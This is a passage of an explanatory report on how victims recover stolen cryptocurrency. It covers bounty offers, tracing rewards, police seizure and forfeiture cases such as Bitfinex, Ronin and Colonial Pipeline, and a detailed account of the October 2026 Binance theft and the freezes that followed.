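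| GMX, 2025 | About $42 million | About $40 million, after ether rose | About 90% |
| Liquid, 2026 | About 4,000 bitcoin | 3,400 bitcoin | 85% |
| Mango Markets, 2022 | About $114 million | About $67 million | 59% |
| Nomad, 2022 | About $190 million | About $37 million | 19% |
| KyberSwap, 2023 | About $48 million | About $4.7 million | 10% |
| Wintermute, 2022 | About $160 million | None | 0% |
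| Chainflip, 2026 | $12.6 million | None announced by the deadline | 0% |

The table lists well-known cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often an offer succeeds. Successful returns attract attention, while most small thefts in which the victim wrote to the thief's address and got no reply are forgotten.

### Who returns the money

Fear of identification seems to have mattered at Poly Network and Euler, where investigators were looking for a particular person who could be arrested. At Mango Markets, Eisenberg publicly admitted involvement within days. The exception is KyberSwap, whose thief refused the offer even though prosecutors were later able to name a suspect. The decision depends on the thief's own estimate of the risk, so an overconfident thief will reject an offer that a better-informed one would take.

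Laundering is easier for smaller sums and for coins without an issuer. The Chainflip thief moved ether into a mixer within eight minutes of emptying the vault. The bitcoin that Liquid's attackers kept stayed at one address until November 28, when they split it between two new ones, according to CoinLab's *Liquid hackers move 598.5 stolen BTC for the first time* (2026). By then its value had fallen from about $47 million to $35.5 million, a loss they would have avoided by selling at once.

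If a state is behind the theft, the thieves almost never do better by returning the funds. North Korea does not extradite its hackers, so a promise not to prosecute is worth nothing to them, and the victim would have to offer more than the entire sum they could launder. Paying them would also risk breaking US sanctions. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reported that, within three days of the theft, the KelpDAO thieves were moving about $175 million through services that hide the trail.

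Bounties could not have recovered most of the money stolen in the first half of 2026. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) attributes about $643 million, or 66% of the total, to North Korea. If North Korea returned nothing and every other thief kept a 10% bounty and returned the rest, victims would have recovered only about 30%.

### Paying the people who trace and freeze

If a thief won't return stolen funds for a bounty, the victim can still offer rewards to others who help recover them. After North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit in February 2025, the exchange offered 10% of any funds recovered with outside help. Bybit would split the reward equally between the business that froze the funds and the people who traced them there. It advertised up to $140 million in rewards.

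The split addresses a conflict of interest. If a trading service charges 0.3%, it earns $3,000 by swapping $1 million for a thief, but would earn $50,000 under Bybit's scheme by freezing the money. The reward doesn't help if the service cannot freeze funds or expects repeat business from thieves. The exchange eXch publicly declined to help Bybit.

In April 2025, two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that 3.84% of the stolen money was frozen and that investigators had lost track of 27.59%. Bybit had received 5,443 reports from the public and judged 70 of them valid. The frozen money came to about $54 million, so the rewards would have been at most $5.4 million. The scheme was cheap because Bybit paid only for results, but little of the money was frozen. Reading the thousands of invalid reports also took up investigators' time while the thieves were still moving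 money.

### Safe harbor for rescuers

Some outsiders can move vulnerable funds to safety before a thief takes them, which is better than tracing them afterward. On July 30, 2023, as thieves were draining pools on Curve, the security firm OtterSec found that another large pool had the same flaw. According to OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline*, its researchers began writing their own attack at 16:00 UTC to rescue the money and had a working version by 18:00. A thief emptied the pool shortly after 19:00, before the researchers had used their attack.

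Rescuers in that position also face a legal risk, because taking someone else's money without permission looks like theft, whatever the motive. The Security Alliance (SEAL), a nonprofit group of security researchers, wrote a *safe harbor* agreement to reduce that risk. A project adopts it in advance and publishes which assets it covers, the address where rescuers must send them, and the reward for rescuers. The project also promises not to sue rescuers who follow the terms.

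The agreement applies only when an attack is already under way. Someone who finds a flaw before then must report it, and may not take the funds and ask for a share. Liquid's attackers would therefore not have qualified, although they did insist that the flaw be fixed before they returned the money, which prevented others from using it to steal the funds again.

The exchange Balancer had adopted the agreement before its funds were stolen in November 2025. After the theft, it proposed paying rescuers 10% of what they had saved, up to $1 million per operation. The cap stops a rescuer's reward from growing with the size of the vault, while a thief's bounty keeps growing, so a large enough vault could still tempt a rescuer to become a thief.

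### Do bounties reward theft?

On September 11, 2026, Blockstream refused the Liquid attackers' demand for a 10% bounty in exchange for the remaining coins. *Liquid側鏈遭駭近2個月後補齊缺口 LBTC恢復1:1比特幣足額儲備* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, reports that the company did not want to set a precedent for extorting open-source developers. If the attackers meant 10% of the whole theft, the refusal cost Liquid about 200 bitcoin, then worth around $16 million. The reserve was full again by November 2. A director of the federation that runs Liquid said Blockstream had supplied the missing coins, so the company seems to have borne the cost of its refusal.

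In the $40 million example, the objection is right if the victim can guarantee immunity. Without that guarantee, the first thief, deciding whether to steal, would expect to lose money either way. Keeping the money would bring $16 million after laundering, but a 40% chance of a $50 million punishment is an expected loss of $20 million, for a net loss of $4 million. Returning it would bring a $4 million bounty, but a 10% chance of the same punishment is an expected loss of $5 million, for a net loss of $1 million. The thief would therefore do better not to steal. With guaranteed immunity, stealing and returning the money would bring a gain of $4 million.

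A bounty that leaves some risk of prosecution can persuade a thief to return stolen funds without making theft attractive in advance. It works on people who underestimated the chance of being found, as Jacob may have. A reliable amnesty would bring back more of the money already stolen but encourage further thefts. Projects can weaken that incentive by paying well for flaws that people report without taking anything. If a report earns $50,000 and a theft followed by a return earns $4 million, a greedy finder will probably choose the theft.

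Victims cannot guarantee immunity. Theft is an offense against the state, so prosecutors can proceed even if the victim withdraws its complaint, as Chainflip offered to do. Curve had no power to keep its promise of no trouble with law enforcement. Courts may consider the return of funds at sentencing, but a thief who reads about Eisenberg's arrest will estimate a higher r than the victim's message implies, and will need a larger bounty.

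Victims can get into legal trouble too. In 2016 hackers stole data from Uber and demanded money. Its security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 through the company's bug bounty program and had them sign confidentiality agreements. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. His crime was hiding the theft from the authorities, so a victim who negotiates in public and tells the police, as Chainflip did, is in a much safer position.

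## Police seizure and court forfeiture

Reporting a theft to the police also starts the slowest recovery process. Investigators trace the money and get a judge's permission to seize it, and a court then decides who owns it. In the fastest case below, investigators seized the money within a month. In the slowest, this took more than five years, and the ownership dispute began only afterwards.

### What each step needs

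Suppose the thief who took the small firm's 100 dollars in ether has swapped it for bitcoin. Investigators can follow the bitcoin from address to address, but the trace is of little use until the bitcoin reaches someone the police can identify or a business that checks its customers' identities.

The investigators then give a judge an affidavit, a sworn statement of why they believe the coins are the proceeds of a crime. The judge can issue a seizure warrant, which lets officers take the coins, or a restraining order, which forbids the holder to move them. The judge can do either without first hearing from the holder.

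To seize bitcoin, officers with a warrant must also find either the private key or a company that controls the coins and will obey the court.

The state becomes the owner only by winning a forfeiture case. In *criminal forfeiture*, a court takes a convicted defendant's interest in the property as part of the sentence. In *civil forfeiture*, prosecutors sue the property itself, so they don't have to convict the thief or even find them, as the law firm Morrison Cohen explains. This helps when no one can arrest the thieves, as with the North Korean hackers whom the FBI blames for the Binance theft. By November 12, US authorities had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the Binance money, according to the Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026).

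Anyone else who claims the property must file by a deadline. In January 2026 a US appeals court ruled against people who had missed their deadline in a dispute over about $125,000 in cryptocurrency (Price, 2026, *6th Circ. Backs Gov't In $125K Crypto Forfeiture Case*). Victims who can't prove they own particular coins may still get money through *restitution*, which a court orders a convicted defendant to pay, or through *remission*, in which the attorney general chooses to give forfeited property to victims.

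### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

The quickest of the well-known seizures followed a ransom payment by Colonial Pipeline, which supplied about 45% of the fuel on the US East Coast. A criminal group called DarkSide disrupted the company's computers in May 2021, and the company paid the group 75 bitcoin, then worth $4.4 million, on May 8.

The FBI followed the coins through several transfers and found 63.7 of them at a single address for which it had the private key. On June 7 a magistrate judge in California authorized the seizure, and prosecutors announced it the same day, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*. The court therefore took up almost none of the 30 days, which investigators spent finding the coins and getting the key. Reporters could not establish how the FBI had obtained the key (The Business Standard's *US seizes $2.3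 mln in bitcoin paid to Colonial Pipeline hackers*).

DW's *US investigators recover crypto from fuel pipeline ransom* reports that investigators believed the hackers were in Russia. The hackers' location did not matter because the FBI had the key and could move the coins without help from Russian police, an exchange or an issuer. US officials also credited Colonial for telling the FBI quickly. A company that had hidden the payment to protect its reputation would have lost the chance to recover the money.

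### Ronin, 2022

In March 2022 hackers obtained five of the nine keys that controlled the bridge between Ethereum and Ronin, a blockchain built for the video game *Axie Infinity*. They used the keys to withdraw 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, worth $625 million at the time. The US Treasury attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

The hackers spread the money over more than 12,000 addresses, according to ForkLog's *Chainalysis helps authorities seize $30m of Ronin hack‑related cryptocurrency*. Researchers cited in The Record's *More than $30 million seized from North Korean hackers* saw them move only about 3,000 ether every two or three days, and at that pace moving all of the ether would take four to six months. Each batch gave investigators another chance to trace the money.

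Nearly six months after the theft, Plante (2022) announced the seizure in *$30 Million Seized*. Plante led investigations at Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, which had followed the funds to where the hackers tried to cash them out and worked with businesses there to freeze them. It was the first time anyone had seized cryptocurrency stolen by North Korean hackers. The seizure succeeded without an arrest or a private key because the hackers had sent part of the money to businesses that cooperated with the police.

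The $30 million was about 5% of the $625 million stolen, but Plante put the seized share at about 10% after adjusting for price changes. By September, the stolen funds had fallen in value to about $250 million, according to *U.S. Recovers $30M from North Korea-linked Crypto Heist*, a report by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. The adjusted figure better measures how much investigators recovered, because the 5% compares the September value of the seized funds with the March value of everything stolen. Ronin's users didn't depend on the seizure, because the company behind the game had repaid them from other money that summer.

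### How the police reached the Bitfinex coins

In August 2016, Ilya Lichtenstein hacked the exchange Bitfinex and stole 119,754 bitcoin, then worth $72 million according to Blockworks' *‘Razzlekhan’ court document riddled with accounting blunders*. He spent the next five and a half years laundering them with the help of his wife, Heather Morgan. The couple used mixers, exchanges that ignored the rules, darknet markets and bank accounts in several countries, according to the Justice Department's *2016 Bitfinex Hack* (2024).

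Even so, about four fifths of the coins never left the wallet that first received them. In early 2022 investigators searched Lichtenstein's online storage under a warrant and found files containing the keys to that wallet. They used the keys to seize 94,643 bitcoin, worth $3.6 billion, and arrested the couple that February.

By then the statute of limitations on the hack had expired, so prosecutors could not charge Lichtenstein with it (Davis+Gilbert (2024)). They could still charge the couple with conspiracy to launder money, because a conspiracy lasts as long as its members keep working at it, and the couple had been laundering until their arrest. Both pleaded guilty in August 2023. In November 2024 a judge sentenced Lichtenstein to five years in prison and Morgan to 18 months.

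A bank recall or an issuer's freeze fails once the money has moved on, but the police can return to a blockchain's records years later. A thief with a large sum has to avoid mistakes for as long as they want to spend it, because each attempt creates new evidence and investigators may need only one mistake.

Waiting doesn't help if the thief never makes a mistake. If Lichtenstein had memorized the keys or kept them on paper in a country that refuses to cooperate, investigators could have watched the 94,643 bitcoin indefinitely without being able to seize them. Travers Smith describes the same limit in English practice, where claimants normally trace stolen coins until they enter a wallet that an exchange or another custodian controls, then ask a court to intercept them.

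### Who owns the Bitfinex coins?

Bitfinex had spread the loss among its customers in 2016. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan* (2025), Bitfinex cut every account by about 36%, including those the hacker had not touched, and gave customers one token for each dollar they lost. By early 2017 they could sell the tokens on the market, redeem them with Bitfinex at a dollar each, or exchange them for shares in its parent company. Those who took shares also received a second token, worth up to a dollar if Bitfinex ever recovered enough of the stolen funds.

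Bitfinex therefore argues that it bore the loss and should get all the coins back. Some former customers reply that the stolen bitcoin were theirs, and that a few hundred dollars in 2016 did not fully compensate them.

The plea agreements provided for restitution to Bitfinex in an amount the court would set. In January 2025 prosecutors asked the court to return the coins in the hacker's wallet to the exchange, and some news reports mistook the request for a decision. The customers objected. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly asked prosecutors to explain further, and by late February they had changed their recommendation to no restitution.

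On April 4 the judge agreed and sent the whole dispute to an *ancillary proceeding*, a separate hearing on who owns forfeited property. Prosecutors had argued that Bitfinex and its customers were not victims for the purpose of compulsory restitution, because American law requires that they be harmed by the offense of which the defendant was convicted, and the laundering, unlike the hack, had not harmed them. The judge relied instead on a rule that lets courts decline to order restitution when the facts are too complicated. In the ancillary proceeding, a claimant has to show a legal interest in the coins that was better than the thief's when the crime took place.

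Sixteen petitioners had filed claims in time. Together they asked for about 4,269 bitcoin, or 4.5% of the bitcoin in the hacker's wallet, and some other coins. One company accounted for 2,770 of the bitcoin claimed. None of these petitioners competed with Bitfinex for the other 90,000 or so bitcoin, but those were also still immobilized in early 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *US Strategic Bitcoin Reserve could lose 30% in one ruling*. The recovered share was still zero nine and a half years after the theft and four years after the seizure.

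Even if Bitfinex wins the hearing, that may not settle matters with its customers. The judge noted that she has no power to make Bitfinex pass on whatever it receives, and that customers must take their complaints about the 36% cut to another court.

The government also has an interest in keeping the coins. In 2025 President Trump ordered it to hold the bitcoin it owns in a national reserve, and the Bitfinex coins make up almost 30% of its holdings by CryptoSlate's count. The order exempts coins that belong to identifiable victims of crime, so a government that wants to keep the coins might take a narrow view of who counts as a victim. Prosecutors did, however, at first ask the court to return most of the Bitfinex coins.

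### How long the other steps take

Ownership disputes also slowed other cases. According to Unlock Blockchain, US authorities spent four years fighting over 69,370 bitcoin linked to Silk Road, a darknet drug market, before a judge ruled on December 30, 2024 that they could sell it. Prosecutors sometimes take years to file. They sued in June 2025 for funds that the exchange BTC-e had held in July 2017, according to a law firm's guide, *Attorneys Filing Claims for BTC-e Civil Asset Forfeiture Proceedings*.

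| Case | What took the time | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline | From payment to seizure | 30 days |
| Ronin | From theft to announced seizure | Almost 6 months |
| Bitfinex | From theft to seizure | 5½ years |
| Bitfinex | From seizure to a decision on ownership | 4 years by early 2026, and unfinished |
| Silk Road coins | Fight over forfeiture | 4 years |
| BTC-e | From the date of the holdings to the forfeiture complaint | Almost 8 years |

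The largest seizure so far may take just as long. On October 14, 2025, US prosecutors filed a civil forfeiture suit against 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. They allege that the coins came from fraud by the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate led by Chen Zhi, whom Cambodia later extradited to China. Five months later, the Justice Department had said little about its plans for the coins and had rejected claims from lawyers for hundreds of alleged victims, according to ICIJ's *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure*. A Chinese state agency has alleged that the US probably obtained the bitcoin by hacking in 2020.

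Other claimants have nothing to do with the fraud. In March 2026 a New York federal court let hundreds of people injured in the September 11 attacks pursue some of the bitcoin as Iranian property (Law360's *United States of America v. Approximately 127,271 bitcoin* (2025)). A 2002 law allows people with terrorism judgments to collect from the blocked assets of the state or group responsible. Another federal court had already rejected some of the same arguments when prosecutors in *United States v. Gutierrez-Ochoa* complained that a group of these creditors had filed thousands of such claims in forfeiture cases across the country. Victims of a theft by North Korea or Iran can therefore expect to compete for whatever the police seize, as the KelpDAO victims had to.

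### Who gains when the price has changed

Seizures take so long that the coins can be worth far more or far less by the time a court returns them. A customer who held one bitcoin at Bitfinex in August 2016 had about $600. The 36% cut took $216, which Bitfinex offered to repay in dollars. At the early-2026 price of $65,842, the missing 0.36 bitcoin would have been worth about $23,700. Bitfinex and the customer can each claim to be asking only for what they lost, because one measures the loss in dollars and the other in coins.

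If the court returns the Bitfinex coins to the exchange, most of the gain will go to holders of the exchange's own token, LEO, whether or not they lost anything in the theft. Bitfinex has promised to spend 80% of the net proceeds on buying back and destroying LEO, which would push up its price. An analyst cited by CryptoSlate estimated that the buyback would use about 75,000 bitcoin, worth roughly $5 billion.

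In Britain, the state may get any rise in the value of seized assets. British authorities hold 61,245 bitcoin, worth $5.1 billion, from a fraud on Chinese investors. On October 12, 2026, the High Court ruled that Chinese law decides the victims' rights in the coins (Daodu 2026, *The UK Government Holds 61,245 Seized Bitcoin*). About 16,000 victims may now receive only their original investment plus interest (U.Today, *UK Court Drops Key Ruling in Massive 61,000-Bitcoin Case*). English law would often let the owner of stolen money claim whatever the thief bought with it, including any rise in the value of the purchase.

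Victims can recover much more if they own the seized asset than if they are only owed money. Suppose a fraudster used a victim's $600 to buy one bitcoin in 2016 and the police seized it. If the coin belongs to the victim, they get the full $65,842 it is worth nine and a half years later. If they are owed only their $600 with 5% annual interest, they get about $954, and the state can keep the rest, nearly $64,900.

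Fraud victims have a stronger claim than the state to the gain in the bitcoin's value, because the state took no risk and lost nothing. The argument for repaying only the money is that many victims never chose to own bitcoin and would have spent or saved the $600 in some other way.

Seized coins can also lose value while the state holds them. The Prince Group bitcoin dropped from about $15 billion to $9 billion within five months, according to Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court*. In Colonial's smaller case, the FBI seized 85% of the coins, but a price drop left them worth only 52% of what the company had paid.

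Selling seized coins immediately would protect victims if the price fell, but they would miss any gain if it rose. If the US had sold the Bitfinex coins in February 2022, victims would have had $3.6 billion to share, compared with about $6.2 billion at the early-2026 price. The state chooses without knowing which option will serve the victims better, and before anyone has decided who they are. Keeping the coins also exposes them to theft. A British officer went to prison for stealing 50 seized bitcoin.

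### Freezing orders and papers served by blockchain

Victims can go to a civil court themselves without waiting for the police. In England and several other countries, a court can issue a *worldwide freezing order*, which forbids a defendant to dispose of assets anywhere in the world, up to a stated value. The applicant must show a good case and a real risk that the defendant will hide the assets, and must normally promise compensation if the order proves wrong. English courts accept claims against "persons unknown", so a victim can apply before anyone has identified the thief.

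An anonymous thief will probably ignore a court order freezing the money. The order matters more to banks and exchanges, which can be in contempt of court if they know of it and help the thief move the money. Abroad, the victim may need a local court to back the order, although some exchanges will cooperate without this.

Courts also expect claimants to notify the defendant, which is difficult when the defendant is known only by a blockchain address. In 2022 a New York court let LCX, a Liechtenstein exchange that had lost about $8 million, notify the thief by sending a token with a link to the court papers to the thief's address. The court also ordered Circle to freeze about $1.3 million in USDC. That summer an English court allowed a similar method for Fabrizio D'Aloia, who had lost money to a fake trading platform.

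This kind of notice lets the case go ahead, and the claimant can win by default if the thief never replies, but it doesn't help find the coins. D'Aloia later sued Bitkub, a Thai exchange through which the stolen tokens had allegedly passed, and lost in 2024. The judge accepted that such tokens are property, but D'Aloia had not proved that the tokens that reached the Bitkub account were the ones taken from him.

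Suing an exchange for weak security checks is difficult too. In November 2026 a federal judge in California permanently dismissed a suit by theft victims against the exchange OKCoin, ruling that its alleged lack of safeguards did not make it liable for their losses (Law360's *OKCoin Beats $2M Hacker Crypto Theft Suit*).

### Judgments against a state

A victim can win in court and still collect almost nothing if a government is behind the theft. North Korea does not answer lawsuits or pay judgments, and it keeps few assets where a foreign court can reach them. The parents of Otto Warmbier, an American student who died in 2017 after being imprisoned there, won a $501 million judgment in 2018. In 2022 a court awarded them $240,300 that had belonged to a North Korean bank, about 0.05% of the judgment.

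Theft victims would have the same trouble with a judgment of their own, so the most promising targets are coins that a cooperative business still holds, like the $30 million from Ronin. North Korea also steals from ordinary users. On November 12, 2026, the Associated Press reported that the FBI blamed the country for FaceStealer, a scheme that combines hijacked messaging accounts with deepfake videos and had taken $400 million in 18 months.

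## The Binance theft of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Token issuers, Arbitrum's security council, US prosecutors and a court in Abu Dhabi have all pursued the stolen money. They have stopped almost half of it from moving, but Binance had recovered only $28 million, or 0.4% of the total, by December 2, according to The Korea Daily.

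### How the thieves got in

According to Binance (2026), whose account is summarized in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the thieves spent five months working their way toward the people who maintain the company's wallets. In June they compromised one engineer's computer. Binance noticed, replaced the machine and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the thieves knew who else worked on the wallets. In September they reached a second engineer through a fake job interview. On October 20 they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to reach the service that signs payments from Binance's hot wallets.

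This service normally signs a payment only as the last step of a customer's withdrawal, but the thieves gave it orders directly. Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. The thieves didn't need one, because the service gave their payments genuine signatures from Binance's own wallets, and the blockchains processed the transactions like any others.

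The AI tool helped the thieves move from one employee's computer to others, but nothing in Binance's description of the theft suggests that it ordered any payments. The analytics firm Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents made decisions in the theft, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). By November 3, Elliptic had traced more than 40,000 transactions across 12,000 wallets, or about one every 11 seconds since the theft. The thieves must have automated these transfers, but an ordinary script could have done that. Blockchain records show where the money went but not whether a person, a script or an AI agent chose the route, so Elliptic's finding is weak evidence that the thieves used no AI agents.

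The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, for the theft, and the tracing company TRM Labs reached the same conclusion. North Korea denies involvement. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts during 2026.

### Four hours

The thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes, according to Novaknown, but kept stealing for hours after Binance learned of the theft.

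| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | Five Binance wallets send the thieves 233.46 million XRP, the currency of the XRP Ledger blockchain |
| Soon after | Other wallets send about 970,500 SOL, 44.2 million OP and 18,270 bitcoin, and the thieves begin to empty a wallet on Ethereum |
| Between about 20:42 and 21:02 | Tether freezes 971.1 million USDT |
| Three minutes later | Circle freezes 823 million USDC |
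| 23:56 | The last unauthorized transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, becomes final |
| 00:08, October 30 | Arbitrum's security council moves the stolen funds on its network |
| 00:10, October 30 | Binance cancels the thieves' access to the Ethereum wallet |

The time of Tether's freeze is approximate because TRM Labs, as reported by Novaknown, counts 37 minutes from the "main sweep", which lasted about 20 minutes. Binance's systems raised an alert about large transfers early on. In Binance's list of events, the bitcoin, worth about $1.4 billion, left after the alert.

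Tether acted before Binance had publicly confirmed anything. A news alert that White reproduces announced Tether's freeze with "no update from Binance still", and Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, called the event "a potential Binance exchange hack" (Huamani (2026), *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted*). By the end of the evening, Tether had frozen at least $1.567 billion of the $1.768 billion in stolen USDT, and Circle had frozen about $800 million of the $823 million in stolen USDC. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said the issuers had blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour (EconoTimes (2026), *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds*).

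Circle had moved much more slowly in April, when it let most of the money from the Drift theft cross its bridge over six hours. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that this time it had acted "in coordination with law enforcement". He did not mention a court order, and the Justice Department did not announce court permission to seize any of the money until two weeks later. An instruction from a federal agency might have been enough under Circle's policy. Either way, the case shows that Circle can get the legal authorization it needs in well under an hour, at least when the victim is the world's largest exchange.

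The thieves also made the issuers' job easier by leaving more than a billion dollars in stablecoins untouched for over half an hour. The thief who robbed Chainflip three weeks later needed only minutes to swap stablecoins for ether and begin hiding it. The Binance thieves may have been too busy emptying other wallets. Swapping $2.6 billion at once would also have driven up the price they paid for ether, so a theft this large may be harder to convert quickly than a small one.

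White's figures show that the share of stolen funds stopped depended heavily on the type of coin. Issuers froze about 91% of the stolen USDT and USDC. Other parties stopped roughly $480 million, or 13%, of the remaining stolen coins, which were worth about $3.75 billion.

Some services tried to block the thieves from using the money, without freezing it. The lending service Aave paused some of its markets so that the thieves couldn't pledge stolen coins as collateral and borrow clean ones, as the KelpDAO thieves had done there in April. A pause doesn't recover stolen money, but this one protected Aave's lenders from losses.

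### Why suspending withdrawals did not stop the thieves

Binance suspended withdrawals soon after the alert. This stopped its software from passing customers' requests to the signing service, but the thieves were not using that software.

On Ethereum, the thieves had also arranged to do without the signing service. They had used it to sign a permission that let their own program spend from a Binance wallet. Ethereum offers such permissions so that an owner can delegate a task to a program without giving it the private key. The permission is recorded on the blockchain, outside the control of Binance's other systems, so shutting down the signing service or changing passwords would not cancel it. The program could spend from the wallet until Binance revoked the permission.

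To revoke the permission, Binance had to record a new transaction signed on behalf of the same wallet. The owner of an ordinary wallet could have done this in seconds with the private key, but Binance's wallet used *multi-party computation*, a technique in which several computers each hold a piece of a key and sign together without ever assembling it. This protects the wallet against a thief who breaks into one of the computers, but it also meant that nobody at Binance had a complete key to use in an emergency. Binance's staff had to develop a special procedure to get a cancellation signed and did not complete it until four hours after the first transfer.

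The thieves sent the network their order for the last theft, of 2,961.9 ether, before the theft became final. The order waited among other pending transactions until a block included it. Binance says it is reviewing its emergency procedures and its controls on what the signing service may sign.

### The council acts again

The thieves also held 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, at an address on Arbitrum. The network's security council took both with the same temporary change to the Inbox contract that it had used in April to take the KelpDAO thieves' ether. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) gives the time as 8:08 am on October 30 in Hong Kong (00:08 UTC). This was about four hours after the theft began, compared with two days in April. The council presumably moved faster because it already had the code and had already debated whether to use it.

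*Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) values the sum at about $30 million, which is less than half a percent of the theft. Freezing the ARB was also useful because its holders vote on changes to the network, and the thieves could in principle have voted with the tokens they stole, as Eisenberg did at Mango Markets. The 74.6 million tokens were about half of the 150 million needed for a quorum in the vote on returning the funds.

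Binance asked the Arbitrum DAO for the money on November 5. A change of this kind needs a week of discussion, a week for a non-binding poll, two weeks of binding voting and a delay of about 18 days. Binance estimated that the process would take 49 days. It asked for no money from the DAO's treasury, and three of its companies offered to cover, without limit, any resulting losses to the Arbitrum Foundation, the developer Offchain Labs or the council members. Binance also promised to pause the proposal if a court order restricted the transfer.

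On December 2 the vote reached its quorum, with 160.6 million ARB in favor, according to CoinLab. Voting was due to close on December 4, so Binance could receive the money on December 22 at the earliest. The council took the funds from the thieves in four hours, but the DAO will need at least 53 days to return them. The ether was worth about $13 million at the price CoinLab listed on December 3, though its value could change with the market before Binance receives it.

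The indemnity makes sense because families with unpaid judgments against North Korea claimed the KelpDAO money before its owners could receive it. The FBI's attribution gives the same families an argument for claiming the Binance funds. Binance would have a stronger reply than the KelpDAO victims, though, because it says the coins on Arbitrum trace back to its own wallets, whereas the KelpDAO thieves had borrowed the coins that the families claimed.

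### Where the money is

Estimates of the amount stolen range from $5.5 billion to $6.43 billion, mostly because sources valued the coins at different times and in different ways. On the first evening, White estimated up to $5.5 billion, counting only assets that the thieves could easily sell. White also cited a $5.9 billion figure from the analytics firm Arkham, but warned that it valued rarely traded tokens at prices no thief would get, and doubted that the bitcoin it included belonged to the thieves. Binance later confirmed that the thieves had taken the bitcoin.

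TRM Labs valued the stolen funds at $6.36 billion, using prices at the time of each transfer. At prices current when it reported, the total was $6.23 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). Elliptic's total of $6.43 billion covers 11 blockchains, while TRM's covers ten. Binance's own figure is $6.34 billion.

Figures for the frozen money differ for similar reasons. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) put it at about $2.7 billion. Binance gave a figure of about $3 billion on October 30 and lowered it to $2.85 billion on November 3, subject to further checks and price changes. Two days later it told Arbitrum's voters that the industry had frozen more than $3 billion. The Justice Department's total of over $2.9 billion includes seized and returned funds as well as frozen ones.

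These reports also include two separate sums of $2.4 billion that are easy to confuse. Issuers froze $2.4 billion in stablecoins in the first hour. TRM Labs said the thieves still held $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, which no issuer could freeze.

The table uses Binance's figure for the theft and the most recent figures for the rest.

| Where the money was | Amount | Share of the theft |
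|---|---|---|
| Frozen or intercepted | About $2.85 billion | 45% |
| In wallets linked to the thieves | About $2.35 billion | 37% |
| Sent to be mixed with other people's bitcoin | About $149 million | 2% |
| Not accounted for | About $1 billion | 16% |

The frozen sum includes the $30 million on Arbitrum and more than $1.2 billion that US authorities had court permission to seize or restrain by November 12, as ABC News' *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026) reports. Prosecutors have since sued for the forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion in USDC. This is about $300 million more than Circle froze on the first evening, so Circle probably froze more later. The $2.85 billion total dates from November 3, so the table may understate what is now frozen.

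Falling prices probably account for most of the last row. Binance valued the theft at about the time it happened, but the amounts in the second and third rows come from Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), published on November 22. Bitcoin fell about 22%, from just under $79,000 on the evening of the theft to $61,200 when DL News reported on the case on November 23. If all of the $3.49 billion that escaped the freezes fell as much, it would have been worth about $2.7 billion by then. Subtracting the second and third rows from that leaves a little over $200 million whose location is unknown, instead of $1 billion. This estimate assumes that Radar Digital's figures use November prices.

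The thieves therefore lost roughly $770 million by holding the coins, about five times the amount they had mixed. The victim lost this value too, in that the same coins would now be worth less if returned.

### What the thieves have moved

The thieves first got rid of coins that someone might still freeze. According to a headline in 品傳媒, by early November they had moved about 80% of the stolen SOL and exchanged it for bitcoin through THORChain. The Bybit thieves had used the same network. On November 7, Elliptic traced about $175 million of the stolen assets into roughly 2,300 bitcoin (EconoTimes, *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)*, 2026). The bitcoin taken directly from Binance had not moved, and neither had most of the ether.

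By November 22 the thieves had sent $149 million in bitcoin through *coinjoins*, transactions in which many people combine their payments so that observers can't tell who paid whom. Much of this was probably bitcoin they had bought in the previous weeks. Investigators can no longer follow this money with any confidence.

This is slow compared with the Bybit theft, when the thieves exchanged most of the roughly $1.4 billion in ether they took within about ten days. The Binance thieves may be waiting for attention to fade, or may have trouble finding buyers for so much. About $2.35 billion was still at addresses known to investigators. Redbord said recovery now depended on whether investigators could find funds at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure them. TRM Labs is alerting exchanges and other partners through a shared warning service called Beacon Network.

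### The Abu Dhabi order

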